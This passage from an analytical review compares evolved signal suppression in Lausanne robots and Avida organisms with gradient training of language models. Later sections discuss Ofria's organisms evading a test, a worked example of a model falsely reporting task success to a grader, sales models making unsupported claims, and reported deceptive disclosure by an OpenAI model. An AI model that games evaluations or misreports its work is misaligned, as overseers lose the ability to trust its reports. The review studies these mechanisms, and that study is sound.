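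This makes the imaginary example with random jumps less plausible for these robots. Jumps at widely scattered times would make sense if each population had to wait for a rare mutation. But about ten large mutations of this gene occurred in each generation, so the timing probably depended more on when lighting up at the food became harmful. Mitri and colleagues also tried a mutation rate a hundred times lower, at which such a mutation would occur about once every ten generations and chance would matter more. However, they lowered the rate only at generation 250, long after the decline.

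Other features of the robots favoured gradual change. The eleven weights that affect the lamp are encoded in 88 bits. About 59% of new robots had a mutation in at least one of those bits. Many of these mutations were small, because for five of the eight bits in a gene, a flip changes the weight by about 0.13 or less.

The inputs also vary while a robot feeds, because the red and blue light reaching its camera changes as other robots come and go. If the weighted sum is close to zero, the lamp may switch on and off several times while the robot feeds. A small mutation can then change how much of the time the lamp is on without keeping it off entirely.

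Selection also weakened as the light became less informative, which would have slowed the end of the decline. Suppose again that the disadvantage of lit feeders equals their share of the population, and ignore new mutations. Their share then takes about 10 generations to fall from 10% to 5%, another 20 to reach 2.5%, and another 40 to reach 1.25%. If the disadvantage stayed at 10%, each halving would take about seven generations. So even if the share dropped suddenly at first, it would approach its final level slowly.

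### Why hiding the food crossed no valley

Little evidence suggests that the unrelated robots had to cross a fitness valley to hide the food. A robot that lights up near the food 40% of the time instead of 50% should attract slightly fewer rivals, and a further reduction to 30% should help it again. Each reduction benefits the robot immediately, even if no other robot changes.

A colony of clones that switches from one established convention to another scores worse if it changes its signal but not its response. In a group of unrelated robots, however, a robot that stops emitting light at the food benefits even though its nine groupmates still respond as before.

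The timing fits this difference. A population that has to cross a fitness valley should stay stable for a long time and then switch at an unpredictable point, and some populations should never switch. The poison-marking populations of 2007 behaved roughly like this, since only four switched in the last 200 generations.

The robots evolved to hide the food without such a wait. After generation 22, their light carried significantly less information than in the random-light control, only six generations after that information had peaked. Floreano and colleagues also found that unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food in all 20 replicates. If evolving this behavior had required crossing a deep fitness valley, some of these populations would probably still have been stuck after 500 generations.

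The direct evidence that every small reduction in lighting up improved a robot's score is weaker. Mitri and colleagues measured selection with a correlation, which shows the overall direction of selection but could miss exceptions. For example, lighting up less could still go with higher scores overall even if robots that lit up 20% of the time did slightly worse than those that lit up 30% of the time.

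A better test would be to take robots from generation 16, reduce the weight between the food sensor and the lamp in small steps, and score each version among unaltered groupmates. If the score rose at every step, there would be no fitness valley along that route. This experiment would be fairly easy to run, but nobody seems to have published it.

The robots' response to blue light changed much more slowly than the light itself. Their attraction fell between generations 36 and 200, taking more than five times as long as the steep fall in information. The decline was also less regular, with a rank correlation with time of −0.8. Weak selection on the response probably explains the difference. A robot slightly too attracted to blue light lost little as long as the light still gave some information, whereas a robot that stopped emitting light at a crowded food source could keep its place.

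### Timing in the other experiments

The other experiments are harder to compare, because the researchers followed different things.

| Change | Reported timing | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated robots hide the food | Information falls steeply from generation 16 to 46 | Average over 20 populations |
| Unrelated robots become less attracted to blue light | Attraction falls from generation 36 to 200 | Average over 20 populations |
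| Robots switch from marking the poison to marking the food | Four switches in the last 200 generations | Number of switches, but not how long each took |
| Clones stop using a search signal | Almost gone by generation 50 | Separate results for one-signal and two-signal populations |
| Harmless prey in Avida look poisonous | Common at the end of about 4,200 generations if the poison is strong | State of the populations at the end |
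| Ofria's organisms stop copying themselves in a test | Copying rates are flat at first and rise later | A recollection without dates |

These numbers of generations cannot be compared directly as measures of speed, because selection differed between the two systems. Only a fifth of the robots reproduced in each generation, which is very strong selection. For the prey in Avida, the strength of selection depended on how many predators there were and what they attacked.

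The Avida mimics could only change their appearance in one step, because the experimenters had provided no intermediate appearance, but mimicry could still have spread gradually through the population. Lehmann and colleagues say that the predators evolved cue recognition rapidly.

Copying rates alone don't show whether deception arrived suddenly in Ofria's organisms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the rates stayed constant under his test and later began to rise. A breakthrough after a long wait could produce that curve, but so could a mutation that appeared on the first day.

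When any rare but successful type spreads, the population's average barely changes at first and then rises noticeably. Suppose that one organism in a population of 3,000 copies itself 10% faster than the others. After about 36 generations, its descendants make up 1% of the population and have raised the average copying rate by only a tenth of a percent. They need another 48 generations to make up half the population, and during that time the increase becomes obvious.

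The delay may also have been real. The organisms had to evolve both faster copying and a way to hide it, and the first mutation might have brought no benefit without the other. In that case, the first mutation would have been neutral rather than harmful, and it could have spread by chance without lowering the population's fitness. The anecdote includes no copying rates or generation numbers, so there is no way to choose between these explanations.

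After Ofria gave the organisms random inputs in the test, gradual change became easier because small improvements were more likely to pass than large ones. An organism that performed a rewarded task one time in ten had a 90% chance of not performing it during the test, while one that always performed it would always fail.

### A complex ability that appeared in one step

Another Avida experiment, in which 23 of 50 populations evolved to compare two numbers bit by bit, shows how a change can be both gradual and sudden. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues traced every ancestor of the most common final organism in one of these populations. They counted only the generations in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent.

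The ability to perform the comparison task appeared at step 111, through a single mutation. But it depended on at least 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Anyone who tracked only the comparison task would have seen no success for 110 steps and then complete success, even though most of the necessary parts had accumulated along the way.

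The mutation just before the breakthrough disabled one of the simplest functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but one of them produced the successful mutant. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could do the comparison, the ability disappeared, so the line had crossed a fitness valley, although a very narrow one.

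It was fairly unusual for the ability to depend on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Of the 23 populations that evolved the ability, five had a harmful mutation at that step, and the ability depended on it in three of those five. The researchers reversed only the mutations at that last step, so earlier harmful mutations may also have been necessary in some populations.

The robots had a much simpler task. A single sufficiently negative weight could keep the lamp off at the food, so they did not need dozens of parts to work together. The result from Avida is therefore a poor guide to how suppression evolved in the robots, but researchers could use the same methods very well to find out.

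### What a line of descent would settle

For the robots, the most useful record would be the ancestry of a few dark robots from late in each replicate, with a measurement of how often each ancestor lit up at the food. A sequence such as 50%, 46%, 41% would show that signalling declined gradually in that lineage, while a drop from 50% to zero between a parent and its offspring would show that it stopped in one generation.

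Researchers would have to test all the ancestors on the same recorded sensor inputs. Otherwise a robot might seem to have changed only because its neighbours had. Recombination also complicates this because a robot, unlike an Avida organism, has two parents and can inherit some of its lamp weights from each. Researchers would therefore need to trace the relevant genes separately.

They would also need the full range of behaviour in every population and generation, to see whether a family that emitted little light took over or all the families reduced their light together. They could then reverse individual mutations, as Lenski and colleagues did, to test whether any harmful mutation had been necessary.

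Storing every genome and each robot's parents would take little space. A thousand genomes of 264 bits take up 33 kilobytes, so the genomes from all 20 replicates and 500 generations would fit into about 330 megabytes. The list of parents would add a little more.

Mitri calculated the strength of selection separately for every replicate and generation, so records of each population's history must have existed. But the 2009 article and the thesis plot the changes over time as averages with standard errors. The 2007 article shows each replicate separately, but only at generation 500.

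None of the experiments on hidden or misleading signals seems to have a published line of descent. The robot populations clearly became darker at the food within a few dozen generations, but it is unknown whether a typical dark robot descended from a long line of gradually dimmer ancestors or had a brightly lit parent.

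## How far the results carry over to gradient-trained models

A network trained by gradient descent has a simpler line of descent than an evolved robot, because each version has one parent, the same network one training step earlier. At each step, a program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score fastest.

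Developers train today's large neural networks, including language models, by gradient descent. The argument that the robots' behaviour could carry over to these networks is that gradient descent, like evolution, keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intended it. The robots' lamps went dark because robots that fed in the dark scored higher. Ying and colleagues place both processes in one history, listing evolved agents that exploited loopholes in their evaluation among the forerunners of deception in language models. The argument against is that the two processes differ in many other ways, and some of those differences helped produce the robots' behaviour.

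### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that a very simple form of evolution, involving only one network, is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. The network's loss, U, measures how badly it performs.

At each step, a program adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the loss does not rise, the program keeps the mutated network. If it rises by ΔU, the program keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the test stricter, and otherwise goes back to the original. For very small σ, the average change in the weights x at each step is

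average change in x = −(βσ²/2) × ∇U(x)

Here ∇U is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The formula describes ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

An example with one weight shows why this works. Suppose that raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.02, so the slope is 2, and that β is 10. A mutation of −0.01 lowers the loss and always passes the test, while a mutation of +0.01 passes with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. If the two mutations are equally likely, more of the downhill ones pass, and the average step is ½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.82 × 0.01, or about −0.0009. The formula gives −0.001.

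Any single run is much noisier than the average. In this example, the weight usually moves by 0.01 at a time, about ten times the average step.

Whitelam and colleagues also consider the strictest test, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The weights still move downhill on average, but the average step is the same length on steep and gentle slopes, much as in clipped gradient descent, a common variant.

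They checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. The same was true of a network with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers, averaged over 100 runs. With larger mutations, the average no longer closely followed gradient descent, although evolution could still train the networks.

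### Conditions that the robots did not meet

The equivalence between neuroevolution and gradient descent is exact only as mutation size approaches zero, and it requires a deterministic loss. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated forms of neuroevolution do not correspond to simple gradient descent. For several reasons, the proof does not cover the Lausanne robots.

The robots' mutations were rare and often large. With eight bits per weight and a 1% chance of flipping each bit, an offspring inherited about 92% of its weights without mutation. In plain binary coding, flips of the top bit move a weight by half its range and account for three quarters of its average squared change. The proof uses a linear approximation of the loss over the width of a mutation. This approximation is poor when a mutation can switch a lamp from always on to always off.

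The robots' scores also depended on the random positions from which each trial began and on the other robots in the group. Because those robots were evolving too, each robot's fitness landscape changed from one generation to the next, whereas Whitelam's network descends a fixed loss landscape.

Whitelam's program compares each mutant with its own parent, while Mitri's experiment ranked 1,000 robots against each other and bred from the best 200. A robot could therefore breed despite doing worse than its parents, or fail to breed despite doing better. Mitri's experiment also recombined the genomes of pairs of successful robots, a step that Whitelam's proof doesn't include.

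Whitelam and colleagues call their result relevant to genetic algorithms that periodically copy the best networks. They reason that if mutating networks match gradient descent on average, some must do better, and a program could select those. This argument concerns how well evolution can perform, and does not imply that evolution and gradient descent find the same strategies when several agents compete.

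Gradient-trained models might often learn to suppress information too. The robots apparently evolved to hide the food's location without going through a harmful intermediate step, so a training method that takes only small steps could probably have found the same behavior. In a negotiation game studied by Noukhovitch and colleagues, a gradient-trained network did learn to mask its proposals.

The choice between evolution and gradient descent probably matters more where a fitness valley separates two outcomes. Large mutations may have helped the four populations that switched conventions in the 2007 experiment. Gradient descent with small steps would be more likely to stay with whichever convention it reached first.

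### The dispute over human evolution

Most debate over whether evolution is a guide to AI training has been about human evolution, not evolved robots. It centres on the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods for keeping it in line with human intentions stop working. People who expect this often cite human history. Evolution selected for reproduction, but it produced brains that learn much faster than genes change and pursue many things besides reproduction.

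Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the rapid growth of human knowledge had causes absent from AI training. Evolution changes a species' genes slightly once per generation, while each animal's brain keeps learning throughout its life. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. For most animals, death erases what the brain learned. He calculates that once human culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of this learning, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it could have through evolution alone.

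Developers train AI by adjusting a network's weights directly. They do not run billions of steps of learning inside each training step and then discard the results, as evolution does. Pope concludes that nothing would cause a sudden leap like the one humans made.

Pope makes a similar argument about goals. People today behave differently from their distant ancestors, and some writers compare this with a trained model that behaves differently once it is in use. Pope, who writes that "Human evolution is not an allegory or a warning," objects that each person's brain learns afresh from different experiences. He says the fair comparison is therefore between two separate training runs, not between one model's behavior in two environments.

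Critics replied that this sets an unusual standard of evidence. They argued that if humans had turned out to pursue reproduction single-mindedly, people would have found that reassuring about AI, so the actual outcome should also count as some evidence. They also questioned Pope's account of the history. Many animals pass on what they have learned, for example through imitation, so the loss of learning at death may not have been the bottleneck he describes. His conclusion holds only if the cause is well understood.

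Pope also lists the steps a developer would have to take to repeat the human case, including deliberately building a second learning process and letting it run unsupervised. Critics replied that such a process would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident.

Pope seems right that the mechanism matters more than the outcome, but "no evidence" is too strong when the mechanism is in dispute. His main objection hardly applies to the robots, because they learned nothing during their lives and selection acted on the weights that controlled their behaviour. In this respect they resemble a network in training more closely than humans do.

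The robots concealed the food's location because their light revealed it, because space around the food was limited, and because the breeding program rewarded each robot for its own score while its rivals carried different genomes. Whether a gradient-trained system would also conceal information depends on which of these conditions its training reproduces.

Some defenders of the evolutionary analogy concede that biological fitness is a shifting target, while much of machine learning uses a fixed loss. They note, however, that reinforcement learning with several agents also has shifting targets.

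### Ten copies of one network

Sharing weights may give AI agents the same reason to be honest that sharing genes gave the clones, depending on how the training program assigns credit.

Suppose ten agents run copies of one network. As in the earlier example of robots that light up at the food, signalling lowers the sender's score by 1 and raises the score of each of the nine others by 0.5. The network signals with probability p, which starts at 0.5.

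If a program selects among groups of clones, selection favours the groups that signal more. Each agent loses p on average and receives 9 × 0.5 × p from the others, for a net gain of 3.5p. The average net gain per agent is 1.75 in a group with p = 0.5 and 2.1 in a group with p = 0.6.

Now suppose a program trains the network with a policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, using each agent's own reward and treating the other nine agents as a fixed part of the surroundings. An agent that signals earns −1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points on average, while one that stays silent earns 2.25. Training on all ten agents' rewards therefore moves the shared weights towards silence, and the average reward falls from 1.75 points per agent towards zero.

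The program calculates the effect of one agent signaling less, but its update makes all ten agents signal less. Each agent avoids the disadvantage of sending its own signal, but it also loses the benefit of the other nine agents' signals, a loss the calculation leaves out.

Giving every agent the group's total reward reverses the result. Each signal adds 3.5 to the total, so signalling raises every agent's reward and becomes more common. Keeping the rewards separate but crediting each one to all ten agents' signals would push the weights in the same direction.

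Relatedness is 1 in all of these cases, so it alone cannot predict the outcome. The clones in the 2007 study evolved helpful signals even when the program selected individuals, because a genome's success depended on how its copies behaved towards each other. A policy gradient that ignores the effect on copies removes that connection.

When developers train a model against itself, the copies' identical weights do not give them a common interest. El and Zou had one model write both of the drafts that competed for an audience, and trained it towards the winning draft. Adding the two drafts' rewards together would have given the same total every time, one win and one loss, so the model would have learned nothing. Training of this kind has to reward one copy for beating the other.

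A shared reward also makes agents useful only to those who share it, so a team with a common score could still benefit from misleading a rival team.

### Suppression without mutation

The robots never completely stopped emitting light near the food, at least partly because mutation kept producing robots that lit up there. A single network has no mutants to bring the signal back. Under a simple policy gradient, its signal would keep fading for as long as training continued, but more and more slowly.

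Suppose that one adjustable weight sets the probability p that a feeding robot lights up, through an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Let d be the number of points that lighting up loses. Then p falls at a rate proportional to

d × p² × (1 − p)²

One factor of p appears because a robot that rarely lights up rarely incurs the loss. The other appears because changing the weight has little effect on the probability near the flat end of the curve.

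If other robots pay less attention as the light becomes rarer, d shrinks along with p, and the rate is roughly proportional to p³. The training time needed to bring p down to a low level then grows with 1/p². If p reaches 10% after 100 units of training, it takes about 400 units to reach 5% and 1,600 to reach 2.5%. With gradient training, the amount left depends on when the developer stops, whereas the robots' light settled at a level that depended on mutation.

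Noise can restore something like the robots' steady state. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, random changes continue even where the slope is nearly flat. Eventually, the probability of any particular setting of the network's weights is proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss. With β at 10, a setting whose loss is 0.01 above the best is 90% as likely as the best one, while a setting 0.5 above it is less than 1% as likely. Habits that barely affect the loss therefore persist, much as the last lit feeders did. Ordinary training is also noisy because each step uses a random sample of examples, but developers usually shrink the steps towards the end, which reduces the noise.

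Some of the results depended on having a population of robots. By the end of the 2009 experiment, for example, most robots never lit up at the food, but a minority often did. A single gradient-trained network can behave differently in different situations or choose at random, but it does not contain rival families with different genomes.

A single trained network also has no counterpart to the few robots whose extreme responses to blue light ruined their scores. If harmful mutations caused those failures, we have little reason to expect similar ones in such a network, even if it learned to hide information in the same way.

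### Starting from human text

The robots started with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned from human writing that includes sales talk, bluffs and lies. Further training can make these behaviors more or less common, but they do not have to arise from scratch.

Pope argues that current models get their values and goals much more from training data than from details such as their architecture. He writes that rewarding an action in one situation mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. This could hardly happen in the robots, because a weight from the food sensor to the lamp affected only the lamp, and only at the food. A language model that learns to exaggerate in sales pitches might also exaggerate in job applications. Pope considers the direct effects of such training manageable, but he expects it to be harder to predict longer-term effects, such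 as those of training new models on the output of old ones.

The starting frequency also affects how sudden a change looks. The table gives the training time for each stage, in arbitrary units, using the same formula but with the behaviour earning a fixed extra reward instead of losing points.

| Rise in the probability of the behaviour | Training time |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| From 1% to 10% | 95 |
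| From 10% to 50% | 13 |

A developer who tested this network occasionally would see almost no change for nearly nine tenths of the time and then a steep rise, even though every update to the weight was small. Evolution would be faster at the beginning, because a rare type that leaves a fixed percentage more offspring than the rest takes about as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% of the population as from 1% to 10%. Many training methods rescale their updates, which would change these times. But a behaviour that pretraining has already made common can spread quickly under any of them, because the network produces it often from the start.

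The way a developer measures the behaviour can also turn a small change in the model into a large change in the result. If a model always gives its most probable answer, raising the probability of a false answer from 49% to 51% changes its output from always true to always false. The robots' lamps had a similar threshold.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns models that made false claims before the experiment began, such as the bidding agents of Ying and colleagues. These agents also revised only their instructions, so their results are not evidence about the timing of deception in gradient training.

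El and Zou did train the weights, but they compared the trained models only with the originals. The unsupported figures in Qwen's social media posts could therefore have increased steadily or all at once.

Saving the network at regular intervals and testing each version would show which it was. With 1,024 posts from each version, as in the final test, chance could easily produce a rise from 2% to 3%, which is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. Several thousand posts per version would be enough to track a change of that size.

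### Misleading a competitor and misleading a trainer

The robots hid information from each other, but they could not mislead the program that scored them. The simulator counted the time each robot spent at the food, and the lamps could change that count only by affecting where robots went. Most experiments on evolved signals have this setup. They provide evidence about agents that compete with each other, but do not test whether training produces agents that deceive the people who train them.

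With language models, the receiver of a false claim can also be the judge whose decisions shape training. In El and Zou's sales task, the simulated customers' choices determined how the model's weights changed, so a customer that accepted a false claim was both misled and a faulty judge. The same can happen when people or other models grade a model's account of its own work, since the grade depends on what the grader accepts as true.

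Suppose a model fails 30% of its tasks and receives 1 point for each task the grader marks as completed. If it reports its failures, it averages 0.7 points. If it always reports success and the grader checks one report in five, it averages 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Training would then favour false reports unless the grader also penalized the ones it caught. The penalty would have to exceed 4 points, since a false report succeeds four times as often as it fails.

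OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not always accurately disclose its actions, according to two September 2026 reports, Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Such tests of a finished model can reveal a problem, but they cannot show when in training it arose or which reward caused it.

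OpenAI plans to look for the cause and, according to Engadget, to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Evaluators of this kind change because people revise them, whereas the robots' attraction to blue light weakened without anyone noticing that the light had become a poorer guide. People can respond faster than evolution and can redesign a test completely, but only if they find the problem.

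The closest case in artificial life is Ofria's organisms, which kept evading his test until he measured their copying rates in the main population instead. A developer can do something similar when a program can check the result directly, for example by running the code a model wrote. This is much harder when the only evidence of what a model did is its own report.
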